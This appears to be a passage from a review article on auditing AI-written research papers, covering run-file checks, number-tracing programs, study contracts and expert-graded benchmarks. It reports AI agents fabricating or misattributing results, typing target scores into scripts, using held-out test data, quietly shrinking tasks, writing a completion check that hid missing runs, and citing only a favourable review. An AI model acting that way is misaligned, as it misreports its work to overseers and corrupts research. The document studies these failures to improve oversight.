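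The reviewer therefore has to judge which objections matter, and models are worse at this. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (Parsa and Rezaei, 2026) had a model generate 256 possible concerns about a paper and compared them with the concerns human reviewers had raised. The full list covered 79 percent of the human concerns, weighted by seriousness. An ideal selection of 32 would have kept all of that coverage, but when models made the selection using only the paper, coverage fell to 40 to 44 percent.

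A careful reader could also find the planted errors from the text, because each one contradicted another part of the manuscript, basic arithmetic or a cited source. Zubeldia and colleagues did not plant flaws such as missing controls or inadequate experiments, because these are harder to score. The urgent-message manuscript contains no such contradiction. A good reviewer might ask how many runs there were, but could not check the agent's answer without the files.

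### How human reviewers compare

Human reviewers also miss major errors, which King and Worthington (2026) list among the well-known problems of human peer review in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, finds AI reviews clearly worse than human ones but acknowledges that spotting errors is a strength of AI. Li adds that tests with planted errors have little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences.

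King and Worthington make the strongest case for AI reviewers. They used 124 papers that academics had sent to a Harvard service for comments before submitting them to journals. The service pays its reviewers well, and 88 percent of the academics who answered a survey rated their reviews as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, judged the AI reviews better than the human ones on every criterion, and former journal editors who compared a sample blind also preferred the AI reviews. The rate of incorrect claims in the AI reviews was about a third of that in the human reviews, and the AI reviews contained no fabricated sources.

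Li objects that AI models reason in similar ways, so one may rate another's reviews more highly. Li also objects that the editors had not read the papers closely enough to judge a review's scientific depth. King and Worthington had anticipated part of the first objection. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style explained the preference, and they checked each review's claims against the manuscript.

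Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, where human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's, and another of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Li reports that authors at AAAI-26 preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, but named weak big-picture judgment, nitpicking and wordiness as the AI reviews' main faults.

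AI can also help human reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites a study in which reviewers received automated feedback on their own reviews. Of these reviewers, 27 percent revised their reviews, and evaluators who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative.

Most of this evidence concerns advice on improving papers rather than decisions to reject weak ones. The Harvard service tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard, so the comparison cannot show which kind of reviewer is better at rejecting unsound work. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI reviews can do human reviewers' job of improving papers, but argues that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts.

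## Checking the paper against code, logs and the approved plan

The urgent-message manuscript omits the number of runs, but the agent's run files (its code, data, logs and intermediate results) may record it. A reviewer can use these files to compare the paper with what the agent did and sometimes to rerun the experiment.

### The same papers with and without their files

Zhang and colleagues had agent-written papers judged both ways in an experiment called ResearchArena. They gave three general-purpose agents 13 fields of computer science and had each agent make three attempts per field, choosing an idea, running the experiments and writing the paper itself. This produced 39 papers per agent, or 117 in all. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5, all models that were current in spring 2026.

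The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which barely separates accepted from rejected human papers, scored each paper from the manuscript alone. All three agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to its run files. They had instructions to compare every number in the paper's tables with the saved results, check that the logs showed real training, and look up the references. Two of the researchers then inspected each paper with its files and reviews. They focused on integrity rather than novelty because whether a reported number matches the saved one is a matter of fact.

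| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the paper alone (0–10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with run files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that contradict their run files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that depart from the planned experiments | 18% | 21% | 33% |

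When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's average score matched the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR 2025. When reviewers could also open the files, average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. One Kimi Code paper on privacy scored 5.30 on its manuscript alone, but all three reviewers who saw its files gave it zero.

The drop in scores is a poor measure of what the files add, because the reviewers changed too. Among the three reviewers that opened the files, Codex gave an average score of 2.9 and Kimi Code gave 5.7, a difference more than three times as large as any of the drops. Zhang and colleagues also did not review human-written papers this way, so nobody knows how far those papers' scores would have dropped.

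The researchers' own inspection is better evidence. They sorted the experimental problems into three types, two of which are hard to detect from the manuscript alone. In papers with fabricated results, the reported numbers or settings disagree with the files. Claude Code, for example, reported testing compilers on 87 benchmark programs when its files supported only 20. Kimi Code wrote target scores into a script and produced its reported results by adding random variation to them.

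A mismatch between plan and execution means the agent left out or changed a planned experiment, such as a comparison with a baseline. The inspectors could detect this because the harness required each agent to save a plan before running anything. Underpowered experiments rely on too little evidence, such as one small dataset. They are often visible in the manuscript. For example, Codex frequently called its own work a pilot study.

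Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top venue. The best average score from the reviewers with file access was 6, while acceptance required 8. More computing power did not help Codex, whose average fell from 4.50 to 4.26 when it repeated the eight fields that needed GPUs on much faster hardware.

### One auditor, different evidence

Luo and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by changing only what the auditor saw. An AI auditor had to decide whether a study contained one of the faults they had investigated, such as choosing a run by its test score. It was right 51 percent of the time when it saw only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74 percent of the time with the logs and code. Its F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

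Human reviewers may need help using the files, since a long project can leave tens of thousands of lines of code. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a research agent that records every step and a separate audit agent that can search those records and rerun analyses. They planted errors in the research agent's work and asked people to find them. Participants who could question the audit agent reported findings that matched the planted errors at nine times the rate of those who had only the paper and the code. A fixed auditor working without people reached an F1 score of 96.5 percent on planted errors.

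The team that built the auditor also planted the errors, and real faults may be harder to find. But the audit agents did find one real fault when they discovered that the research agent had gained access to the test set while developing a model. The researchers restored an earlier version of the project, blocked access to the test set and reran the affected work. This meets the working definition of rejection, because the failed check led them to remove the tainted result instead of improving the paper's wording.

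### Reading code and rerunning it

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Text* that reading the code and rerunning it expose different faults. A reader can spot a result that someone typed into a script, a component that the program never calls, or a dataset much smaller than the one in the paper. Rerunning the code can show whether this version produced the reported numbers, which reading cannot, but a rerun can also reproduce those numbers when the code does something other than what the paper describes.

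The auditing system ReAgent lists a paper's claims, looks for the code behind each one, and then runs the relevant experiments. It may repair a file path or a software setting, but it must not change the method, because an auditor that fixed the experiment would be testing its own work.

The winning run in the urgent-message study would pass both checks, because the code trains the weighted classifier as the paper describes and running it again gives 90.3 percent. To find the fault, the auditor also has to ask why the agent reported that run.

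### Tracing a number to its run

Checking whether each number in a paper comes from the result it supposedly describes takes fewer resources than rerunning a large experiment. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that does this without a language model. They tested it on papers from Into the Unknown, a benchmark of open research problems that has its own integrity check.

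The program extracts numbers from the paper with the words around them. It then collects numbers from the result files and logs with their labels, such as a column heading or file name. It leaves out the agent's notes and code, because a number there may not have come from an experiment. Finally, it looks for saved numbers that round to the reported ones.

Several unrelated values may match, so the program scores each match by the words the two contexts share:

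s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Here C is the set of words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words that label the saved value. Suppose the paper gives 90.3 percent for "weighted classifier test accuracy", and a result file contains 0.903 under "weighted test accuracy". The two sets share three words and contain four distinct words in total, so the score is 3/4, or 0.75. If 0.903 also appears under "baseline loss", that match scores 0. The program requires a score of at least 0.12.

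To guard against coincidental matches, the program repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers, such as 90.1 and 90.5. If any of these decoys scores as high as the real number, the program does not certify the claim. In one real paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value occurred 24 times in its files, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the program did not certify it. Human annotators agreed that the number was not the result the paper described.

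The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, 158 came from the right result, and 53 had no proper support. In 47 of those 53 cases, the number appeared in the agent's files, but in the wrong place. Agents presented a standard deviation as an error rate, credited a baseline's score to the new method, and reported one run as the average of three. One multiplier of 1.57 matched only a log line that recorded a time of 1.57 seconds.

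| Check | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The value appears somewhere in the files | 100% | 94% |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program | 49% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, shown the best matches | 95% | 36% |

Searching the files for the value is almost useless, because finding it multiplies the odds that a number is supported by only 1.06, no more than the check that the code ran. The program is much more selective, and 78 of the 85 numbers it certified were supported. But the hand-labelled sample contained extra certified numbers, and in an ordinary paper the program would certify only about a third of the supported numbers.

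Most of the numbers the program failed to certify were supported, so treating "not certified" as "false" would mostly reject supported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending the uncertified numbers to a person, with a language model helping to sort them. Among numbers not used to tune the program, the program and Claude both accepted 52, of which 51 were supported.

They conclude that agents usually misattribute real numbers rather than invent them, and estimate that misattribution accounts for 81 percent of unsupported numbers. That estimate may include some inventions, because 88 percent of the deliberately wrong decoy values in their own test also appeared somewhere in the files. An invented number would therefore often match something by accident, and an annotator could label it as misattributed. Still, patterns such as a baseline's score credited to the new method suggest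 that many of the misattributions are real. A simple remedy for these is to have the agent's software insert each value directly from the result file, so that the agent never retypes it.

Agents differ widely in how traceable their numbers are. Across 99 papers, the program certified an average of 76 percent of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the averages for the other seven agents ranged from only 8 to 17 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 14 percent, even though the benchmark's AI judge had rated its integrity almost as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper, so it may have checked little beyond the headline results.

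Verdicts also depended on the judge. On 30 of the submissions, a different model in a different harness passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge passed 6. Each judge nearly always repeated its own verdicts even though the two disagreed, so consistency does not show that a judge is right.

A certified number can still mislead, because deleting runs from the record can make a number easier to certify. If the agent in the urgent-message study kept all twenty runs, the other scores would probably match some of the decoys, and the program would leave the 90.3 for a person to examine. If the agent deleted the other nineteen, the decoys would match nothing and the program would certify the 90.3.

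### What the run files cannot show

A more capable reviewer would not solve this problem if the files lack the necessary information. Waks and Glocker (2026) argue this in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, using the example of a results folder with a missing file. One approved plan requires that file for the claim, while another makes it optional. The study is acceptable only under the second plan, although the folder is the same in both cases.

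A reviewer who sees only the folder must give the same verdict in both cases or, if the verdicts vary at random, accept with the same probability in both. The pass rates *a* and *b* are therefore equal for this kind of fault, so a pass gives no information about it.

Their example is a plan for 24 runs, of which an agent completes and reports 20. Suppose the folder contains twelve runs of the ordinary classifier, averaging 88.1 percent, and eight of the weighted one, averaging 89.1. If the plan called for only these 20 runs, nothing is missing and weighting gains a point. But if it called for twelve of each, four weighted runs are missing. If those four had averaged only 80 percent, the average of all twelve weighted runs would be 86.1, two points below the ordinary classifier. The 20 reported results are consistent with each other under either plan.

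An agent can lose runs without any intent to mislead. When jobs time out, a script that averages only the finished runs omits them without warning. Waks and Glocker want the plan to state in advance how to treat failed runs, and the record to account for all 24 runs, with a retry counted as another attempt at the same run. They still allow an average to leave out some runs, since some failures have nothing to do with the method.

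The argument holds only if the folder contains no trace of the plan. A settings file that lists 24 starting points would reveal the missing runs, and so would a log of the crashed jobs. This is a good reason to keep complete logs where the agent cannot edit them.

### Study contracts

Waks and Glocker propose a "study contract", a record of the plan that a person approves before the experiments begin. It covers the question, the data, the methods to compare, the metrics, the expected runs and the evidence each claim needs. It also records who approved the study and how the plan may change. The agent can read the contract and suggest revisions but cannot approve them. The design has four properties that software can check.

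| Property | Requirement | Effect on the urgent-message study |
|---|---|---|
| Binding to the plan | Digital fingerprints link the approved plan to what the computer runs, and a later edit cancels the approval | If the plan includes tuning the baseline, the agent cannot quietly skip it |
| Complete count of runs | The record accounts for every expected run, including failures and retries | If the plan lists twenty runs, the agent cannot report one and omit the rest |
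| Limits on claims | Each claim states the people, data and comparison it covers, and missing evidence blocks broader claims | Without a test on new customers, the paper cannot claim a gain for them |
| Human approval | Only a person with a verified identity can approve the plan, waive a requirement or release the report | The agent cannot approve its own study, and a reply in a chat does not count |

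A study can meet the contract and still be unsound. If the person who approved the plan overlooked the faulty split, the agent could follow the plan exactly and still get an inflated score. The contract also relies on records that the agent cannot rewrite, or it could alter the evidence to fit the plan.

Waks and Glocker tried the idea on eight pairs of small study packages, each pair containing one clean package and one with a planted fault. A rule-based checker that compared the approved plan with the executed study caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms on the clean packages.

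They also showed each package, without the approved plan, to 18 AI judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The judges could report a fault, call the package clean or abstain. In the 144 cases that had a fault, the judges flagged a fault in 104, abstained in 32, failed to return a usable answer in 8, and never called the package clean.

The 18 judges caught contradictions more often than omissions. When a package contradicted itself, for example because the compared methods had received unequal training, 16 to 18 of them noticed. Only two flagged a missing description of how the data had been split, and only one flagged a missing results file.

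Waks and Glocker warn that the comparison between rules and language models was unfair. The checker had the approved plan and a rule written for the particular fault, while the judges had neither and were instructed to abstain when they lacked information. The researchers had also written all eight pairs themselves. The checker's perfect score therefore shows that the rules worked as intended, but not that they would beat a language model with the same information. The researchers propose that comparison as the next experiment.

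The abstentions matter in practice because a workflow has to decide how to handle them. The judges explicitly cleared only 74 of the 144 clean cases, so a lab that accepted only cleared packages would reject 49 percent of the clean ones. If it accepted everything the judges had not flagged, it would let through 28 percent of the faulty ones. Giving the judges the plan might reduce both error rates, though nobody has tested this.

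### Whether the files are available

All these checks need material that developers often don't release. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed in August 2026, 83 percent had released code and 71 percent had released prompts, but only 38 percent had released seeds or execution records. That last figure was only 41 percent among the 22 systems from 2023 or later, so older systems don't explain the gap.

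Sixteen systems disclosed how they had selected the results they reported, information that the urgent-message paper lacks. That count is less certain than the others because a second person, who classified ten of the systems from abstracts alone, agreed with the first on only 60 percent of the labels for selection, compared with 90 percent of those for released materials. Ding and colleagues did not test whether any of the published code still runs.

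Published code may also be of little use without the data. Shen and colleagues examined 188 project folders produced by an automated research system called AutoSOTA but could not audit 92 of them. In 79 cases, a dataset or a trained model was unavailable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program failed to process 33 of 135 submissions, nearly all because the files were too large or took too long to search.

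Shen and colleagues classed the 92 folders as unverifiable rather than inconsistent, which is fair to the agents. But if a journal accepts unverifiable papers, an agent can avoid the audit by omitting its data, and rejecting them all would exclude some sound work. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for all agent-written research. This is easier for agents than for human researchers, because a harness can save every command automatically.

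*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes that agents record, while they work, which result supports each claim and which evaluator accepted or rejected it. A checker could then follow those links instead of inferring them from shared words, but it would still have to confirm that the linked result supports the claim.

### Plans that can change

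The main objection to approved plans is that research depends on changing them. An agent that notices something odd in its third experiment should be able to investigate it. The AIRA2 agent, for example, kept a promising idea only because it saw that training had ended too early and trained the model for longer. Under a plan that fixed the training time, it would have discarded a good method.

Waks and Glocker reply that the contract can fix the rules for changing the plan instead of fixing every step. The rules specify which decisions may depend on earlier results, which options the agent may try, when it must stop, and how the list of expected runs may grow or shrink. In the AIRA2 case, a suitable rule would have let the agent extend training for any model that was still improving, including the baseline. To go beyond the rules, the agent can either ask a person to approve an amendment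 or continue in an exploratory branch whose results support only weaker claims.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a platform for analysing brain scans that works in a similar way. For each block of work, a contract lists the analyses the agent may choose from, the records it must produce, and the conditions for calling in a human researcher. In one example, the agent must stop if it makes no progress within three cycles of analysis and criticism, or if the reviewer raises a serious objection that it cannot resolve.

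Exploratory results can still be valuable if researchers label them as exploratory. In the template from *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), researchers declare which analyses test a hypothesis and which only suggest one. They also report how many versions of a prompt they tried beforehand, which models they used in development, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. This partly addresses the worry that researchers can run a released model many times before they preregister. However, the disclosure depends on their honesty unless the harness recorded those trials.

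If the rules let the agent try any setting and stop whenever it likes, they permit the search for a lucky run that the contract should prevent, but if they are too narrow, the agent has to wait for a person whenever an experiment turns out unexpectedly. Waks and Glocker have so far implemented only a small part of the scheme, mainly the rules for starting and retrying runs, so there is little evidence about how strict the rules should be.

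Waks and Glocker also expect agents to adapt to the check. An agent that earns credit for every approved claim could propose small, safe studies that easily satisfy their contracts. In ResearchArena, Codex planned about six experiments per paper, compared with thirteen for Kimi Code. Its papers had by far the fewest mismatches with their files, but 41 percent had too little evidence to support a useful conclusion. Codex wasn't rewarded for meeting a contract, so this isn't an example of an agent adapting to the check, but it shows that papers can match their files and still contribute little. Waks and Glocker therefore want future tests to hold the difficulty of the question fixed and to measure scientific usefulness separately from compliance.

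## Testing agents on unanswered questions with criteria set by experts

A paper can match its files and follow its approved plan but still answer its question badly. If the question is new, graders also have no published answer to compare the paper with.

Researchers have tried two ways to address this. In the first, a scientist writes down what an acceptable paper must contain before any agent starts work. In the second, the agent gets a question that human researchers have answered in unpublished work, so the graders know the subject thoroughly and the agent cannot look up the answer.

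### Conditions written before the papers exist

*Into the Unknown* (Kim, Geng and colleagues, 2026) took the first approach. Scientists linked to US Department of Energy national laboratories supplied 15 follow-up directions to their own papers that nobody had yet pursued. The directions cover quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and machine learning for science. An agent gets the original paper, a task description and a computer, and has to write the follow-up paper, with no time limit and up to five attempts.

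One direction concerns SNAP, a method for estimating the energies of atoms and the forces between them. The agent must replace SNAP's hand-designed numerical description of each atom's surroundings with a learned one. It must test the new method on tantalum, using between 5 and 95 percent of the training data with ten random draws at each level, and then on at least one of three other metals. The best outcome is to match the accuracy SNAP reaches with all the training data while using half of it or less.

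The scientists wrote only two or three sentences per direction, plus any constraints. Claude Opus 5 expanded these into a task description and a rubric, which the scientists then revised line by line, making 112 edits. One draft presented a pattern from the original paper as general, although it held only for models trained in a particular way. Another required success on a "vast majority" of five test functions, and the final version requires four.

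The counts from Alfaqeeh and colleagues average about 79 criteria per paper, so scientists probably left most of them as the model worded them. A scientist editing a long draft can easily correct a wrong statement but may not notice that an important condition is missing.

### Three gates and 135 papers

Each paper has to pass three gates. For integrity, its numbers must come from recorded output and its methods must match the code. For completeness, the agent must deliver everything the task requires, including records such as a plan dated before the evaluation and a training log for each random seed. For sufficiency, the work must meet the scientist's conditions for success.

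A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, inspects every paper and its files four times. A criterion counts as met only if at least three of the four runs give it the highest rating. To pass a gate, a paper must meet every criterion in it under strict grading, or 90 percent of them under looser grading.

Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. In the last three columns, the first number is how many of the 15 passed under strict grading, and the second is how many passed at 90 percent.

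| Agent | Integrity criteria met | Other criteria met | Integrity gate | Completeness gate | Sufficiency gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 / 13 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 / 9 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
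| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

None of the 135 papers passed all three gates, and 114 failed on integrity. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the integrity gate, including the only complete submission from any agent.

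The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 papers, numbers that contradict the evidence in 85, and claims of work that the agent had not done in 68. In 23 papers, the agent had used held-out data during development.

Many of the faults behind these counts are less serious than fraud. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read the judge's explanations and found papers that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. Papers failed the criterion against typing results directly into the code only about 1 percent of the time.

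The completeness gate was even harder to pass. According to the judge, 128 of the papers lacked adequate files or records. Some of the missing material is paperwork, but a reviewer would need the plans and logs to discover that an agent had left out a run.

### When one failed criterion fails the paper

Strict grading is hard to pass because the rubrics are long. About 18 of the 79 criteria concern integrity. If an agent meets each of these independently with probability *q*, its chance of meeting them all and passing the gate is q^18. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8 percent of the integrity criteria, which gives a 67 percent chance, close to its actual pass rate of 73 percent. An agent that meets two thirds of them, as Claude Fable 5 does, would pass on fewer than one paper in a thousand. To have an even chance of meeting all 79 criteria, an agent would have to meet each one with a probability of 99.1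 percent.

The strict result of zero therefore gives little indication of how close an agent came. The looser grading shows that the papers failed on more than a single technicality. GPT-6 Astra's average paper missed about ten of the 61 criteria that don't concern integrity. At the 90 percent level, only four of its papers passed the sufficiency gate, so at most four could have passed all three gates. Six of the nine agents still had no paper that passed on integrity.

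Strict grading also treats all faults alike. A paper that reports ten seeds when the experiment used nine fails the integrity gate, as does one with invented results, though a journal editor would ask for a correction to the first and reject the second.

More basically, nobody knows whether the scientists' conditions can be met. No human team has attempted these directions under the same rubric. Matching SNAP's accuracy with half the data, for example, may be impossible. Some of the 83 papers that the judge found had missed a scientific target may be competent tests of an idea that does not work.

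Agents do far better on tasks that a scientist has already solved. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra completes 68.1 percent of 70 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completes 63.3 percent. The tasks come from workflows that the contributing scientists had already run, so each has a known solution. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two benchmarks also differ in how much work they require and how they grade it.

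### Checking the judge

Kim and colleagues compared the judge's assessments with those of the scientists who wrote the original papers. These scientists read three anonymous follow-ups to their own work, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kim and colleagues split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms, then checked whether the rubric covered each one and whether the judge's assessment matched it.

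| What the scientist commented on | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved its goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses, as a journal reviewer would see them | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Scientific quality and impact beside the original paper | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The rubrics already covered most of the weaknesses, which eases the worry about AI-drafted criteria. But the judge's ratings agreed with fewer than half of the criticisms about quality and impact. In one case, a scientist criticised a paper for summarising earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge had given the paper top ratings on two criteria on this subject because it compared its method with several others.

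The comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it measures how often the judge missed a fault but not how often it failed something a scientist would have accepted. None of the papers met all the conditions, so a judge that marked every criterion as failed would have agreed with every complaint the criteria covered. The scientists also did not read any papers by GPT-6 Astra, the agent that came closest to passing.

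Repeated grading gave fairly stable results. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5 percent of 52 papers the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual criteria, but changes in its judgments more often affected whether a paper passed a gate.

GPT-6 Astra also grades its own papers, which score highest. To test for favouritism, it helps to compare its grades with those of the second judge that Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried, which ran on a competitor's model, Claude Opus 5.5. That judge passed twice as many papers on integrity. It failed papers by OpenAI's agents on 1.3 percent of the integrity criteria, while GPT-6 Astra failed them on 3.5 percent. Self-preference therefore probably doesn't explain OpenAI's lead.

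Opus 5.5 was most lenient with Anthropic's own agents, whose failure rate fell from 16.7 to 8.1 percent. With only 30 papers, this could be due to chance. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last, so the ranking is more reliable than the number of passes. Nobody has had human experts settle the disagreements between the two judges.

### A completion check that repeated the mistake

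To find out why the papers fell short, Kim and colleagues read the full records of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work, for example by treating a narrow check as proof that it had met a broad requirement. In 34, it noticed that it had not met a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

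In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the launch script included them at only one setting. Fable 5 then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished. The program took its list of expected experiments from the launch script, so it reported 41 of 41 complete even though four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on that result in later reviews of its work.

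The program detected crashed runs but could not detect a run missing from the list it had copied. If Fable 5 had built the list from its original plan, the same few lines of code would have detected the omission.

GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the tantalum direction, got a weak result and reported it as such. Its method beat SNAP when trained on 80 percent of the data but lost when trained on all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent reported that it also missed the data-efficiency target and did worse on all three other metals. The agent then wrote the paper around these results and checked that its records were complete. This reporting is honest, so a workflow that filters out false claims should let it through. Kim and colleagues object that the agent stopped looking for a better method when it still had time to find one.

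The 58 out of 64 figure may not apply to the newest agents. Kim and colleagues drew the 64 runs from 105 submissions, which they describe as covering all nine agents, but nine agents with 15 papers each would make 135. When discussing run times, they also call GPT-5.6 Sol the only agent with papers that pass the integrity gate. This is true only if GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are excluded, so the audit probably predates both.

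Among papers by the same agent, those that took longer did not meet noticeably more criteria. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found that papers from longer runs did not have noticeably better integrity, after accounting for differences between agents and tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro took a median of 19.5 hours per paper, while GPT-6 Astra took 1.3 hours.

### Questions with unpublished answers

Experts who have spent months on a question can recognise faults that nobody thought to include in a rubric. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, uses this knowledge in what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The method is a type of "open-world evaluation", in which researchers study a few long, realistic tasks in depth.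 *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* recommends using such evaluations alongside benchmarks.

They ran two shadow evaluations, using papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when a model becomes less accurate on new data, even though nobody yet knows the right answers, and stay silent when the data change harmlessly.

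Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 for model use, additional money for GPUs, full internet access and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. It could delegate work to helper agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1. The personality agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait largely by counting words typical of it. The reviewer, David Africa, called this potentially circular, since the training could make those words more frequent without changing the trait more deeply. The alarm agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal exists. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof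 by example' fallacy".

The engineering went well by comparison. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their own GPU setups and needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. Most of the collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

### Ideas dropped on weak evidence

Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents then tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the tests failed. The alarm agent ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours and did not try a fundamentally different one in the remaining days.

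The personality agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. When the first method produced some positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It also gave up its most ambitious claim, that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, because of one early test.

Small experiments like these often reject ideas that work. If a test detects a working idea only 30 percent of the time, an agent that drops every idea after one failed test will discard 70 percent of the working ones. The agents also started with their most ambitious idea each time, so hasty rejections pushed them towards their weakest one.

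The number of good ideas they lost is unknown. Nguyen wrote that the signals tested for the alarm also fail in practice, so the agent may have been right about them and wrong only to generalise from them.

Some of the agents' checks did work. When a replication seemed to reverse its main finding, the alarm agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. The personality agent compared its method with a rival method under an equal training budget, and the result overturned the agent's main claim. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught every case before the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or distorted data to make its paper more attractive.

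### Criticism answered with caveats

Each agent also had its drafts reviewed by a helper that saw only the PDF. All ten reviews of the alarm paper gave it 4 out of 10, a "weak reject". They also identified the central problem. One objected, essentially as Nguyen did, that six failed statistics cannot show that looking inside the model brings no advantage.

The objection came in a long list that included minor complaints, and the agent gave them all similar weight. It added caveats and narrowed its claims but did not redesign the experiments. In a progress report on the personality project, Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting".

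Narrowing a claim after a failed check is a legitimate form of rejection, and it helped keep unsupported claims out of the papers. But an agent that only narrows its claims will produce a defensible paper that few people need. A stronger experiment might have supported the original idea or properly refuted it, and the agents could have afforded one, since each spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

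The experimental design may have encouraged this behaviour, because each agent had to hand in a paper and could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which barely distinguishes accepted human-written papers from rejected ones, gave favourable verdicts on all four drafts it reviewed. Both agents mentioned these verdicts in their final reports, although every other verdict they had received was a rejection.

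The helper's reviews look much better, but they cover only two papers, both bad, so they cannot show that it is a good judge. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. Testing the helper's judgment would require also giving it some papers that experts consider good.

### How much two rejections can establish

Two rejections are very little data, compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 84 percent. At a conference that accepts 32 percent of submissions, two randomly chosen human-written papers would both be rejected 46 percent of the time. The reviews are more informative than the count because they describe specific flaws in the reasoning, and anyone can read them in full.

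The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have marked down approaches that differed from their own. Africa's review included a side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of the original one, which is fair only if the agent could have worked out that point from the question. Both reviewers also coauthored the study that reports the rejections.

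The researchers who led the project also have a stake in the debate. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of them acknowledge that they are known for believing that AI is unlikely to drive its own rapid improvement soon. This view could affect which questions they chose and how they read the logs, which provide much of the evidence for the agents' poor judgment.

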